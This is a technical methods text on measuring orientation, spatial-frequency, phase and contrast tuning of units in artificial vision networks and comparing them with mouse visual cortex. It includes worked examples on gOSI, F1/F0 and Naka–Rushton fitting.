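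At the lowest frequencies, the image holds less than one full cycle of the stripes. At 0.01 cycles per pixel, vertical stripes complete 0.8 of a cycle across 80 pixels, and horizontal stripes 0.6 of a cycle down 60 pixels. The average brightness of the image therefore changes with phase, by up to 0.12 in either direction for vertical stripes and 0.25 for horizontal ones. A unit that responds only to increases in overall brightness would respond about twice as strongly to horizontal stripes, and so would seem tuned to orientation. Testing with square images would remove this bias, if the network accepts them.

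A grating too fine for the pixel grid appears as a coarser one, an effect called aliasing. The limit along a row or column, called the Nyquist frequency, is 0.5 cycles per pixel, and 0.32 is well below it. Jang and Tong tested 25 frequencies from 4.48 to 112 cycles per 224-pixel image, or 0.02 to 0.5 cycles per pixel, so their highest frequency is exactly at the limit. If the pixel coordinates are whole numbers, vertical stripes at this frequency appear at full contrast for two of their four phases and as uniform grey for the other two. This does not happen with oblique stripes of the same frequency, so the effect depends on orientation.

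A network can also undersample the image internally. AlexNet applies its first filters every four pixels. At 0.25 cycles per pixel, vertical stripes shift by one cycle between neighbouring filter positions, so every position along a row gives the same response. The second layer then receives a uniform pattern, although the first layer resolved the stripes. Transformers divide the image into patches, and *IRIS* limits its gratings to 0.75 · P/2 cycles per image, where P is the patch size, to stay below the sampling limit set by the patches. For 16-pixel patches in a 224-pixel image, this gives 6 cycles, below the limit of 7. For 32-pixel patches, the formula as printed gives 12 cycles, well above the limit of 3.5. Calculating the cap from the number of patches would avoid this error.

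### Recording the responses

The experimenter switches the network to evaluation mode and passes each image through it once. One presentation is enough in this mode, whereas in training mode many networks silence random units or rescale each response according to the other images in the batch, so the same grating could give different values.

The result is a four-dimensional array, R[orientation, phase, frequency, unit]. For one of the digital twins, it holds 16 × 16 × 8 × 108 = 221,184 responses. The full array is worth saving because an experimenter can use it to compute every curve and index described below and change the averaging later without running the network again.

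Averaging the table over phase makes it directly comparable with the maps of orientation against spatial frequency that Ringach and colleagues obtained for mouse neurons.

### Averaging over phase

Averaging over phase removes all orientation tuning from a purely linear unit. Before rectification, a first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of pixel values, so its response to a grating has the form

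z = z₀ + A · cos(φ + ψ)

The constant z₀ is the response to uniform grey, and ψ is an offset that depends on the filter. The amplitude A depends on how well the grating matches the filter, and all the orientation tuning is in A. When phases are spread evenly over the cycle, the cosine averages to zero, so the mean response is z₀ for every orientation.

Suppose a unit has z₀ = 0 and a response amplitude of 4 for vertical stripes and 1 for horizontal stripes. At four phases 90 degrees apart, its responses are 4, 0, −4 and 0 to vertical stripes and 1, 0, −1 and 0 to horizontal stripes. Both sets average to zero, so the averages don't show the unit's preference for vertical stripes. After rectification, the responses are 4, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 0, 0, 0, and their averages of 1 and 0.25 show the four-to-one preference.

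If the constant z₀ is larger than A, the response never falls below zero, so rectification changes nothing and the average is still flat. If z₀ is negative, rectification sharpens the tuning. For example, if z₀ is −0.5 and the amplitude is 1 at the best orientation and 0.6 at another, the average response over 16 phases to the weaker orientation is about 12% of the response to the best one.

Other studies combine phases differently. *IRIS* takes the root mean square over phase, and Ayzenshtat and colleagues used the maximum in their model of mouse neurons.

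| Way of combining phases | Result for a linear unit | Orientation tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | z₀ | Lost |
| Mean after rectification, z₀ = 0 | A/π | Kept |
| Root mean square | √(z₀² + A²/2) | Kept, but weaker if z₀ is large |
| Maximum | z₀ + A | Kept |

The mean after rectification is the closest match to firing rates, which cannot be negative. The complete loss of tuning affects only the first layer, because later layers receive input that has already passed through a rectifier. The 108 encoder outputs can therefore show orientation tuning after phase averaging, even though they can be negative.

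The number of phases also affects the measured tuning. For a rectified unit with z₀ = 0, the average over four phases ranges from 0.25A to 0.35A, depending on where the stripes fall. The grating formula fixes the phase at one corner of the image, so the position of the stripes over a central filter changes with orientation. A unit that responds equally to all orientations could therefore appear to vary by 41%. Using 16 phases reduces this error to about 2%.

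### Which spatial frequency to use for the orientation curve

Lima and colleagues averaged over all eight spatial frequencies as well as over phase. This uses all the data, but it includes frequencies to which a unit barely responds, and these dilute its tuning if the unit has a steady baseline response.

Averaging responses across spatial frequencies can blur orientation tuning when a neuron's preferred orientation changes with frequency. Ayzenshtat and colleagues found such shifts in mouse neurons, and *Emergent Orientation Selectivity from Random Networks in Mouse Visual Cortex* describes them in many but not all neurons, in both calcium imaging and intracellular recordings. The shifts alone have a modest effect. For example, averaging two equally strong cosine-shaped curves whose peaks lie 23 degrees apart lowers the global orientation selectivity index (gOSI) from 0.5 to 0.46.

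The alternative is to use each unit's preferred frequency, as neuroscientists often do. *Functional architecture for speed tuning in primary visual cortex of carnivores*, for example, reports orientation selectivity at each neuron's preferred spatial and temporal frequency. *IRIS* instead uses the frequency at which each unit's selectivity index is highest. This is riskier because a unit may hardly respond at its most selective frequency, and taking the highest of five values pushes the index up. Tariq and colleagues used one fixed frequency for every channel, the one to which human vision is most sensitive, so channels that prefer much finer or coarser stripes may have looked unselective.

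When comparing a network with neural recordings, it is best to choose the spatial frequency in the same way for both. If the recordings were made at each neuron's preferred frequency, each network unit should be analyzed at the frequency that gives its strongest phase-averaged response.

The order of the steps can also affect the result. Lima and colleagues averaged responses across spatial frequencies to find the preferred orientation, then measured the spatial frequency curve at that orientation. Suppose a unit's response to vertical stripes is 6 at each of two frequencies, and its response to horizontal stripes is 10 at one and 0 at the other. Vertical has the higher average, so this procedure selects vertical and misses the strongest response, which a joint search over orientation and frequency would find.

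### Preferred orientation and gOSI

To compute gOSI, the experimenter treats each response as an arrow. Its length is the response r, and its direction is twice the orientation, because stripes look the same after a turn of 180 degrees. Adding the arrows and dividing by the summed responses gives

gOSI = |Σ r(θ) · e^(2iθ)| / Σ r(θ)

Mazurek and colleagues call this quantity one minus the circular variance. The preferred orientation is half the angle of the summed arrow.

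Suppose a unit responds with 4, 3, 0 and 1 to orientations of 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. The doubled angles are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, so the arrows for 0 and 90 degrees point in opposite directions, as do those for 45 and 135. The sum of the arrows has components 4 − 0 = 4 and 3 − 1 = 2, which give it a length of 4.47. Dividing this by the total response of 8 gives a gOSI of 0.56. The sum's angle is 26.6 degrees, so the preferred orientation is half that, 13.3 degrees. The method can therefore find a preferred orientation that lies between two tested ones.

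A unit has a high gOSI only if its peak is narrow and it responds weakly to other orientations. A unit that responds equally to vertical and horizontal stripes and to nothing in between has a gOSI of 0 because its arrows cancel, so its preferred orientation is meaningless.

To measure tuning width alone, *IRIS* fits a von Mises function, a bell-shaped curve for circular data, and computes the half-width at half-height as ½ arccos(1 − ln 2/κ), where κ is larger for sharper tuning. *IRIS* assigns a width of 90 degrees whenever κ is below ln 2, or about 0.69. However, the formula is valid down to half that value, and at κ = ln 2 it gives a width of only 45 degrees. The published cut-off therefore makes some broadly tuned units look broader than they are.

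Tariq and colleagues scored selectivity by summing the squared differences between each response and the peak. Doubling all of a unit's responses quadruples this score. The score can rank channels within a layer, which is how they used it, but it cannot be compared with gOSI.

### The effect of subtracting the minimum

The gOSI formula assumes non-negative responses. If some are negative, the sum in the denominator can approach zero and the index can exceed 1. Lima and colleagues' encoder outputs can be negative, so they subtracted each curve's minimum before computing gOSI, as does *IRIS*.

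Subtracting a unit's minimum response changes what gOSI measures. Consider a unit whose orientation curve is 10 + 0.2 cos(2θ), so its response varies only between 9.8 and 10.2. The length of the summed arrow, divided by the number of orientations, is 0.1, and the mean response is 10, so gOSI is 0.1/10 = 0.01. Subtracting the minimum of 9.8 leaves 0.2 + 0.2 cos(2θ). The arrow is unchanged, but the mean response falls to 0.2, so gOSI rises to 0.1/0.2 = 0.5.

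After this subtraction, every cosine-shaped curve has a gOSI of 0.5, however shallow it is. The index would also rise to 0.5 for a sinusoidally tuned mouse neuron that started at 0.36. It now reflects only the curve's shape and not its depth, so it isn't comparable with values computed directly from firing rates. The preferred orientation stays the same.

Common tests for selectivity do not exclude nearly flat units. *IRIS* shuffles the orientation labels many times and counts a unit as selective if fewer than 5% of the shuffled curves reach the index of the original curve. With 36 orientations, most shuffled versions of the curve above have an index below 0.3, so the unit easily passes with its index of 0.5. *TAVAE* (2026), a model of visual cortex, keeps a unit if a von Mises curve explains at least 50 percentage points more of the variance than a flat line. By this rule, 1,415 of its 1,799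 units are orientation-selective. The nearly flat unit would also pass this test, because a von Mises curve fits its tiny variation almost perfectly.

For units whose responses can be negative, gOSI also depends on an arbitrary sign. If a unit's output is linear and the next stage multiplies it by learned weights, reversing the signs of both the output and those weights leaves the network's predictions unchanged, but it can change gOSI. For example, a unit that responds with 1 to one of 16 orientations and 0 to the rest has a gOSI of 1. With the sign reversed, it responds with −1 to that orientation and 0 to the rest. Subtracting the minimum changes these responses to 0 for that orientation and 1 for the other 15, which gives a gOSI of 0.07.

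If a layer's outputs are rectified, the simplest solution is to use them without subtraction. Another option is to subtract a fixed reference. Mazurek and colleagues describe tuning curves with the neuron's response to a blank screen subtracted, and the equivalent for a network is its response to a uniform grey image. If the nearly flat unit responds to grey with 9, subtraction leaves 1 + 0.2 cos(2θ) and a gOSI of 0.1. Experimenters who subtract the minimum should also report how much each curve varies relative to the unit's response to all gratings.

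### The spatial frequency curve

The spatial frequency curve shows the phase-averaged response at the preferred orientation for each frequency. The simplest estimate of a unit's preferred frequency is the tested frequency with the highest response. In the 2,048-image grid, neighbouring frequencies are 0.71 octaves apart (an octave is a doubling of frequency), so this estimate is coarse.

Lima and colleagues refined it by fitting a difference of Gaussians, which subtracts one bell curve from another:

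R(f) = R₀ + A₁ · exp(−(x − μ₁)²/2σ₁²) − A₂ · exp(−(x − μ₂)²/2σ₂²), with x = log₂ f

The first bell curve describes excitation and the second describes inhibition. Each has its own height A, centre μ and width σ, and R₀ is the baseline. They ran each fit from five different sets of starting values, kept the best result and took the highest point of the fitted curve within the tested range.

The function has seven adjustable parameters and is fitted to only eight points, so it can follow almost any smooth set of responses. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the unit combines excitation and inhibition in this way. The threshold for accepting a fit was also low (R² ≥ 0.10). The fit is best used to estimate where the peak lies between the tested frequencies.

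Jang and Tong instead averaged over orientation and took the tested frequency with the highest response. Their frequencies were evenly spaced in cycles per image, so the lowest two were an octave apart and the highest two only 0.06 octaves apart. This spacing resolves high preferred frequencies well but low ones poorly. Tariq and colleagues used radially symmetric patterns instead of gratings so that a channel's preferred orientation would not affect the result.

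No method can find a spatial frequency preference outside the tested range, so units that peak at the lowest or highest tested frequency should be counted separately. A test can also miss a preferred orientation if the tested orientations are too far apart. For example, a unit that combines stripes across the whole width of an 80-pixel image at 0.32 cycles per pixel could have a peak only a few degrees wide, which could fall between two orientations 11.25 degrees apart.

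### Phase sensitivity

The phase curve contains the 16 responses at the preferred orientation and frequency, without averaging. F0 is their mean, and F1 is the amplitude of the sine wave that best describes one full cycle of variation. In the notation of Lima and colleagues,

F1/F0 = 2|R̂₁| / max(|R̂₀|, 0.000001), where R̂ₖ = (1/16) · Σ R(φ) · e^(−ikφ)

A rectified cosine, the textbook simple cell, has a ratio of about 1.6. The model complex cell with the response |cos φ| + |sin φ| has a ratio of 0 because its response varies four times per cycle rather than once. The ratio cannot exceed 2 if responses cannot be negative. Neuroscientists conventionally call cells with a ratio above 1 simple and those with a ratio below 1 complex.

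These limits do not hold for units that can be negative. A linear unit with an amplitude of 1 and a mean of zero has a ratio of a million, because the formula divides by 0.000001. The median is therefore a safer summary than the mean. A high baseline causes the opposite error. A linear unit with the response 10 + cos φ has a ratio of 0.1 and looks like a complex cell, although all its variation follows the phase.

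### Converting cycles per pixel into cycles per degree

To convert a network's spatial frequencies, the experimenter has to assume how many degrees of the visual field the image covers:

cycles per degree = cycles per pixel × (image width in pixels / image width in degrees)

Lima and colleagues assigned their 80-pixel-wide input a field of 120 degrees, so 0.126 cycles per pixel is 0.126 × 80/120 = 0.084 cycles per degree. They could base this field on a physical scene because their networks learned from video recorded as mice moved around. ImageNet photographs have no common field of view, so Jang and Tong assumed a 35-millimetre camera with a horizontal field of 54 degrees to decide how much to blur their training images. They noted that photographs taken with more zoom would need stronger blur.

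| Image width | Assumed field | 0.1 cycles per pixel equals |
|---|---|---|
| 80 pixels | 120° | 0.067 cycles/degree |
| 224 pixels | 8° | 2.8 cycles/degree |
| 224 pixels | 54° | 0.41 cycles/degree |
| 224 pixels | 120° | 0.19 cycles/degree |

If a network's 224-pixel input image is assumed to cover 8 degrees of visual angle, a unit can prefer stripes too fine for a mouse to see, while the same unit's preference falls within the mouse's range if the image is assumed to cover 120 degrees. An experimenter could therefore choose an angle that makes the network's average preference match the mouse's, so a match counts as evidence only if the angle was fixed before looking at the results. Tuning width in octaves and the ratio between two units' preferred frequencies do not depend on the angle chosen.

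Even in the animal experiment, a single factor for converting distance on the screen to visual angle is only approximate when the screen covers a wide field. Ringach and colleagues placed a 60-centimetre-wide screen 20 centimetres from the mouse, so that it covered 112 degrees. At that distance, a centimetre of a flat screen covers 2.9 degrees in the centre and 0.9 degrees at the left and right edges. Unless the software corrects for this, evenly spaced vertical stripes have about three times as many cycles per degree at those edges as in the centre.

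When converted using a field of 120 degrees, the 2,048-image grid covers 0.007 to 0.21 cycles per degree, a wider range than the mice were tested on. Ringach and colleagues stopped at 0.15. *Feature selectivity is stable in primary visual cortex* describes static gratings from 0.0125 to 0.15 cycles per degree and notes that most responsive mouse V1 neurons prefer 0.15 or lower. Only five of the eight network frequencies fall within that range, so a fair comparison would compute the network's preferences from those five.

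### Excluding unresponsive units

Some units give the same output for every grating, often because their input never rises above the rectifier's threshold. Their indices are undefined or meaningless. Lima and colleagues counted a unit as responsive if at least one of its tuning curves varied by more than 0.000001. They used the index from a given curve only if that curve also met this minimum.

A fixed threshold of 0.000001 removes only units that are almost perfectly constant. The nearly flat unit with responses between 9.8 and 10.2 has a range 400,000 times larger. The threshold may also miss some constant units, because networks usually store numbers with about seven significant digits, and the smallest possible step near a value of 10 is then also about 0.000001. Rounding errors could therefore push a constant unit past the threshold, and subtracting the minimum would turn those errors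 into an apparent orientation preference. A threshold set relative to the unit's typical response, such as 1% of it, would avoid this problem.

Units that respond to very few stimuli need a separate rule. In AlexNet, Pospisil and colleagues found that 13% of units gave no response to any of their 362 shape images, and another 7% responded to only one. They measured the sparseness of each unit's responses by their kurtosis, which is high when a few values are extreme, and kept only units within the range found in V4 neurons. The same method would work with gratings as the stimuli and V1 neurons as the reference.

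The results should include the number of excluded units, since about half of the neurons in some mouse recordings do not respond to gratings either. Excluding unresponsive units from the network but keeping unresponsive neurons in the mouse data would create a difference in average selectivity unrelated to tuning.

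## Measuring contrast responses and fitting the Naka–Rushton function

The 2,048 gratings described above all have full contrast, so measuring contrast curves requires separate images. These curves are usually fitted with the Naka–Rushton function, but the fit gives a C50 for almost any rising curve, including one that never levels off. This matters for networks because the simplest ones have exactly straight contrast curves.

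### Where the function comes from

In *S-potentials from colour units in the retina of fish (Cyprinidae)* (1966), Naka and Rushton measured how a voltage in the retina of the tench, a freshwater fish, changes with light intensity. They noted that one would expect their equation if signals from the cones raised the conductance of a cell membrane in proportion to the light caught.

Suppose the membrane has a fixed leak conductance g₀ and a light-driven conductance kI, where I is the light intensity. The voltage then depends on the light-driven share of the total conductance:

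V = Vmax · kI / (kI + g₀) = Vmax · I / (I + I₅₀), with I₅₀ = g₀/k

In dim light the leak dominates, and doubling the light nearly doubles the voltage. In bright light the leak has little effect, and the voltage levels off at Vmax. Biochemists use the same formula, the Michaelis–Menten equation, for the speed of enzyme reactions.

In 1982, Albrecht and Hamilton applied the function to neurons in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. The version for cortex replaces light intensity with contrast and adds an exponent.

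### The formula and its parameters

R(c) = R₀ + Rmax · cⁿ / (cⁿ + C50ⁿ)

- R₀ is the response at zero contrast, when the image is uniform grey.
- Rmax is how far the response would rise above R₀ if contrast could increase without limit. The curve gets ever closer to this ceiling without reaching it, a property of saturating functions that *Reassessing the Evidence for Capacity Limits in Neural Signals* stresses. The response at full contrast is therefore always less than R₀ + Rmax.
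- C50 is the contrast at which the response has risen by half of Rmax. If contrast is on a logarithmic axis, changing C50 slides the curve sideways without changing its shape.
- The exponent n sets the steepness. To take the rise from 10% to 90% of Rmax, contrast has to increase 81-fold if n is 1, ninefold if n is 2 and threefold if n is 4.

Physiologists use the first three parameters to describe how a neuron's response changes with conditions. *Modulation-Specific and Laminar-Dependent Effects of Acetylcholine on Visual Responses*, a study of rat V1, distinguishes changes in baseline (R₀), response gain (Rmax) and contrast gain (C50). *Contrast gain control in the cat's visual system* (1985) reports that adaptation to different contrasts shifted the curves of most cortical neurons along the logarithmic contrast axis, changing their C50. A feedforward network with fixed weights does not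 adapt in this way, so its units' C50s do not depend on earlier images.

*The time–intensity uncertainty principle in vision* reports that exponents are typically 2 to 3 for single V1 neurons and about 1 for measures that pool many neurons. Pooling flattens the curve because steep curves with different C50 values add up to a gradual one. Camillo and colleagues found shallower curves than the typical single-neuron ones in individual mouse neurons, with a median exponent of 0.99 when they fitted each neuron's responses across contrast and temporal frequency together.

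### Negative and falling responses

Some network units can have negative outputs, and some respond less as contrast rises, so Lima and colleagues used a signed version of the function, in which Rmax can be positive or negative. With R₀ = 5 and Rmax = −3, the response falls from 5 towards 2, and C50 is the contrast at which half of that drop has occurred. In physiology, *Neurons in primary visual cortex represent distribution of luminance* had already used a negative gain for neurons whose firing decreased with luminance.

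With the signed version, the grating that evokes the highest response can be the wrong choice. If every grating pushes a unit below its response to grey, that grating is the one that affects the unit least, and a contrast curve measured with it would be nearly flat even if other gratings suppress the unit strongly. Choosing the grating that moves the response furthest from the response to grey avoids this.

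Neither version can rise and then fall. For neurons that do, De Franceschi and Solomon (2018), in *Visual response properties of neurons in the superficial layers*, used a modification that Peirce had proposed:

R(c) = R₀ + Rmax · cⁿ / (cˢⁿ + C50ˢⁿ)

Their recordings came from the superior colliculus of mice, a midbrain area that receives most of the retina's output. If s is 1, the function is the standard Naka–Rushton function. If s is greater than 1, the denominator eventually grows faster than the numerator and the response falls. The response peaks at a contrast of C50/(s − 1)^(1/sn).

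In this version, C50 and Rmax no longer have their usual meanings. With n = 2, s = 2, C50 = 0.3, Rmax = 1 and R₀ = 0, the response peaks at 5.6 at a contrast of 0.3 and drops to 1.0 at full contrast. It first reaches half its peak at a contrast of about 0.16. It is therefore better to read the peak and the half-peak contrast off the fitted curve than to report the parameters.

How often the extra parameter is needed depends on the brain area. *Contrast Adaptation Contributes to Contrast-Invariance of Orientation Tuning of Primate V1 Cells* (Nowak and Barone, 2009) found that responses fell at high contrast in 13 of 81 marmoset V1 cells. In macaques viewing textures, *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* reports such falls at none of the recording sites in V1, 3% in V2 and 47% in V4. The modification may hardly matter for averages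 over a whole sample. *Multilayer Perceptron Neural Network Model* (2025) fitted both functions to local field potentials, which are voltages summed over many cells near an electrode. The average scores were 0.90 for the standard function and 0.91 for the modified one.

### The fitting procedure

1. *Choose the contrast levels.* Lima and colleagues used 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.32, 0.64 and 1. Zero contrast gives R₀ directly. The doubling steps suit neurons that saturate early, but they leave only two levels above 0.32, so a unit that starts to level off at 0.7 would look as if it did not saturate. A network's responses are free of noise and cheap to obtain, so it is worth adding evenly spaced levels between 0.3 and 1.

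2. *Draw the gratings at each unit's preferred orientation and spatial frequency.* Several units often share the same pair, and Lima and colleagues ran each pair only once. With 8 contrasts and 16 phases, a pair needs 128 images, so 108 units need at most 13,824. The images should stay in floating-point format. At a contrast of 0.02, an image with 256 grey levels would draw the whole sine wave with about six of them.

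3. *Average over phase at each contrast.* As with orientation, this leaves nothing to measure in a purely linear unit, for which the amplitude of the response over the cycle is the better measure.

4. *Set bounds.* De Franceschi and Solomon kept n between 1 and 4 and s between 1 and 3. Camillo and colleagues instead added small penalties to the fitting error that grew with C50 and with the distance of n from 2. They did this because some of their data were nearly linear, and a wide range of parameter values then fits about equally well. Lima and colleagues list no bounds for their contrast fits.

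5. *Start the fit from several places and keep the best result.* A search from a single start can stop at a poor solution. Reasonable starting values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 for C50, each combined with 1, 2 and 4 for n. There is also a way to avoid starting values. Once C50 and n are fixed, R₀ and Rmax are the intercept and slope of an ordinary linear regression. A program can therefore try every combination on a fine grid of C50 and n, solve for the other two parameters exactly and keep the combination with the smallest error.

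6. *Apply a cutoff for the quality of the fit.*

### How good a fit has to be

Published cutoffs differ widely.

| Study | Responses | Contrast levels | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima and colleagues | Network units | 8, from 0 to 1 | R² of at least 0.10 |
| De Franceschi and Solomon | Mouse superior colliculus, spikes | 5 or 7 | Normalized log-likelihood of at least 0.5 |
| Pham and colleagues | Mouse V1, calcium | 6, from 0.04 to 0.85, plus blank | R² of at least 0.8 |
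| Tang and colleagues | Mouse LGN, spikes | 6, from 0.10 to 0.98 | 95% of variance |

De Franceschi and Solomon's score is 0 for a model that always predicts the average response across stimuli and 1 for a model that reproduces the measured responses exactly. In *Functional implications of orientation maps in primary visual cortex*, Koch, Jin and colleagues (2016) required an R of at least 0.95 for recordings from cat V1. If R is the correlation between the data and the curve, the curve had to explain at least about 90% of the variance.

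Lima and colleagues call their thresholds loose criteria for descriptive summaries, and an R² threshold of 0.10 is very loose. Suppose a unit's responses to their eight contrasts are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 1, 0.6 and 0.2. The response at full contrast is only a fifth of the peak, but a standard Naka–Rushton curve that rises steeply and then stays level still has an R² of about 0.59. The unit therefore passes and is given a C50, even though its response falls at high contrast instead of saturating.

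The R² cutoff should be stricter for network units than for neurons. Part of the error in a neural fit is noise from a limited number of trials, which no smooth curve could explain. A network in evaluation mode has no such noise, so all of the error comes from the function having the wrong shape. An R² of 0.95 or higher is a reasonable requirement. Even a fit this good is weak evidence of saturation, because the function can also approximate a straight line.

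### Two definitions of C50

The half in C50 can refer to Rmax, as in the formula, or to the response at full contrast, as in the mouse values given earlier. Take R₀ = 0, Rmax = 1, n = 2 and C50 = 0.5. The response at full contrast is

1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8

Half of this is 0.4. Setting c² / (c² + 0.25) = 0.4 gives c² = 0.167, so c = 0.41. The same curve therefore has a C50 of 0.5 by one definition and 0.41 by the other. In general, the half-response contrast h is

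h = C50 / (1 + 2 · C50ⁿ)^(1/n)

| C50 in the formula | Half-response contrast, n = 1 | Half-response contrast, n = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Infinite | 0.50 | 0.71 |

For a neuron that does not saturate, the formula's C50 can be arbitrarily large, while the half-response contrast stays below 100%. Nowak and Barone redefined both Rmax and C50 because 34 of the 81 cells in their marmoset sample did not saturate and the fitted C50 could exceed 100% contrast. For a similar reason, Koch and colleagues recalculated both parameters from the fitted response at full contrast.

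Lima and colleagues report the formula's C50, so their values must be converted before they can be compared with those mouse values. A mouse neuron with a half-response contrast of 0.5 and an exponent of 2 has a C50 of 0.71 in the formula. With the same half-response contrast and an exponent of 1, its curve is a straight line and the formula's C50 is infinite. The half-response contrast is better for comparison because it can be read off any rising curve, with or without a fit.

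The baseline has to be subtracted first. If a unit's response is 1 to grey and 1.8 to full contrast, half of the total response is 0.9, which is below the baseline of 1. Half of the rise is 0.4, so the unit is halfway up at a response of 1.4.

C50 doesn't show how abruptly a response grows, so Camillo and colleagues also report the dynamic range, the distance between the contrasts that give a quarter and three quarters of the full-contrast response. It is 0.5 for a straight line through zero and smaller for a steep curve. Koch and colleagues devised a saturation index that measures how far the curve bulges above or below a straight line from the half-response point to the full-contrast point. The index is 0 for a straight line, 1 for a response that jumps to its maximum and −1 for one that stays at half its maximum until full contrast. The example curve above, with n = 2 and C50 = 0.5, has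 an index of about 0.22. Both measures remain usable when a unit does not saturate.

### Why a plain network need not saturate

*What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (Hadji and Wildes, 2018) describes traditional neural networks, whose units pass their weighted sums through a saturating function such as a sigmoid. The saturating function makes a unit's response level off, whereas a rectifier's output has no upper limit.

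In a network with filters, rectifiers and pooling but no biases, the output of every stage is proportional to the grating's contrast, provided that the input codes mean grey as zero. The input at contrast c is then c · g, where g is the full-contrast grating, and scaling any stage's input by c scales its output by c.

1. A filter without a bias gives Σ w · (c · g) = c · Σ w · g, which is c times its output at full contrast.
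2. Rectification keeps the factor, since max(0, c · z) = c · max(0, z) whenever c is not negative.
3. The largest of several values that all contain the factor c is c times the largest of the original values. The same is true of their average, so pooling keeps the factor too.
4. The next layer receives c times its full-contrast input, and the argument starts again.

Every unit in every layer therefore obeys

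R(c) = c · R(1)

The response is exactly proportional to contrast for any grating at any phase, and so is the average over phase. This holds for any weights, so it is true both before and after training. Preferred orientation, gOSI and F1/F0 are therefore the same at every contrast, as long as the responses are well above rounding error.

The response of a single rectified filter with amplitude a, averaged over phase, is a/π at full contrast, as in the earlier table of ways to combine phases. At contrast c, the average is therefore a · c / π.

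Now give the filter a threshold t, which is the same as a bias of −t. The response to phase φ becomes max(0, a · c · cos φ − t). As long as a · c is below t, the unit is silent at every phase. Above that point the average is

R(c) = (1/π) · [√(a²c² − t²) − t · arccos(t / (a · c))]

With a = 1 and t = 0.2, the unit is silent up to a contrast of 0.2. Its response is 0.072 at a contrast of 0.5 and 0.225 at full contrast, so half the contrast gives only about a third of the response. The half-response contrast is 0.64. At high contrast the curve approaches a straight line with slope a/π. The curve resembles those of the mouse LGN neurons that did not respond to low contrasts but responded more and more strongly as contrast rose further.

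A positive bias also makes the curve flat at low contrast. While the bias is larger than a · c, the rectifier cuts nothing off, and the average stays equal to the bias. At higher contrasts the average rises.

A single rectified filter cannot saturate, whatever its bias. At any one phase, its output is zero on one side of a certain contrast and a straight line on the other, so the slope never decreases as contrast rises. Averaging over phases preserves this property, so the curve is straight or bends upwards. The same is true after average or max pooling over several such filters. If a unit in a plain network does level off, the cause must be negative weights on some of the inputs to a later layer.

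### Fitting a straight line

When a program fits the Naka–Rushton function to a straight line, it finds no best value for C50. With n = 1 and a true response of c, the curve that matches the response at full contrast is

R(c) = c · (1 + C50) / (c + C50)

At a contrast of 0.5, where the true response is 0.5, this gives 0.67 if C50 is 1, 0.52 if it is 10 and 0.5025 if it is 100. The fit keeps improving as C50 grows, so the program raises C50 until it reaches the upper bound. If there is no bound, it stops when the improvements fall below its tolerance. Either way, the C50 it returns depends on the program's settings and doesn't measure a property of the unit.

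A good fit does not show that the fitted parameters are meaningful. If C50 is capped at 1, the highest possible contrast, a function with an exponent of 1.3 still fits a straight line with R² above 0.99 at the eight contrasts that Lima and colleagues used. The exponent is also meaningless in this case, because it increases to compensate for much of the limit on C50.

Averages over a layer then depend on the bound. If 60 of a layer's 100 units saturated with a C50 of 0.3 and the other 40 were linear, the mean C50 would be 0.58 with a bound of 1 and 4.18 with a bound of 10. The median would be 0.3 either way, but it would move to the bound if more than half of the units were linear. Studies should report the bound and count units with a C50 at or near it separately.

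Recordings from animals have the same weakness in a milder form. In *Dark-adaptation in the eyes of a lake and a sea population*, the light source was too weak to saturate the shrimps' eyes, and the fitted parameters partly depended on one another. Camillo and colleagues fitted a normalization model to the average response of their mouse neurons. It explained 98% of the variance, but a wide range of parameter values did about as well. A model linear in contrast explained 97% with two fewer parameters.

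A direct check is to fit a straight line to every contrast curve alongside the Naka–Rushton function. If the line fits nearly as well, the unit is linear over the tested range and has no C50 to report. A unit with a threshold also needs to be compared with a simple power function of contrast, because its curve bends upward instead of levelling off. A straight line fits this curve badly, but the Naka–Rushton function fits it well with a C50 so large that the function reduces to a power of contrast.

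### What can bend the curve

Real networks rarely meet all the conditions of the proportionality argument.

Biases are the most common exception. As contrast rises, units cross their thresholds at different contrasts, and each crossing changes the slope of the contrast response in the units downstream.

Mean luminance acts like a bias if the input does not code grey as zero. In the images of Lima and colleagues, mean grey is 0.5, so the output of a first-layer filter is b + 0.5 · Σw + c · Σ w · g. The middle term is constant, so a filter whose weights sum to 0.4 behaves as if its bias were 0.2 higher. With this coding, a border of zeros around the image is also black instead of grey.

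Batch normalization sounds as if it should produce saturation, but in evaluation mode it acts as a bias too. During training, it subtracts the average of a unit's outputs over the current batch of images and divides by their standard deviation. In evaluation mode, it uses stored values m and s from training, so the output is

γ · (z − m) / s + β

where γ and β are learned constants. This multiplies z by a fixed number and adds another. Nothing in it depends on the contrast of the image. One of the encoders that Lima and colleagues tested combines batch normalization with rectifiers, so its contrast curves can bend because of the added constants, but not because of the division. If an experimenter leaves the network in training mode by mistake and tests one contrast per batch, the division almost cancels the effect of contrast, and the curves come out nearly flat.

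Opposing inputs can produce true saturation without division. Suppose a unit in a later layer receives one input equal to the contrast c and subtracts another equal to max(0, c − 0.3). The unit's response rises to 0.3 and then stays there, because further increases in the two inputs cancel. If the subtracted input has a weight of 1.2 instead of 1, the response peaks at 0.3 and then falls to 0.16 at full contrast.

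Divisive normalization can also bend the contrast response curve. According to Hadji and Wildes, Fukushima's Neocognitron, a forerunner of today's convolutional networks, already included a divisive step. AlexNet also has one after each of its first two layers, where it divides every rectified response by (2 + 0.0001 · S)^0.75, with S the sum of squared responses in five neighbouring channels. The divisor stays nearly constant while responses are small but grows noticeably once they reach a hundred or more.

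### How divisive normalization produces saturation

In the equation that Camillo and colleagues use, the response of neuron i is

Rᵢ = Dᵢⁿ / (σⁿ + Σ Dₖⁿ)

Dᵢ is the neuron's own input, the sum runs over all neurons in the normalization pool, and σ is a constant. If every input is proportional to contrast, then Dᵢ = c · dᵢ, where dᵢ is the input at full contrast. Writing P for the sum of all dₖⁿ gives

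Rᵢ = (dᵢⁿ / P) · cⁿ / (cⁿ + σⁿ / P)

This is the Naka–Rushton function, with Rmax = dᵢⁿ / P and C50 = σ / P^(1/n). At low contrast, σ dominates the denominator and the response grows as a power of contrast. At high contrast, the pool dominates and grows by the same factor as the neuron's input, so the response levels off.

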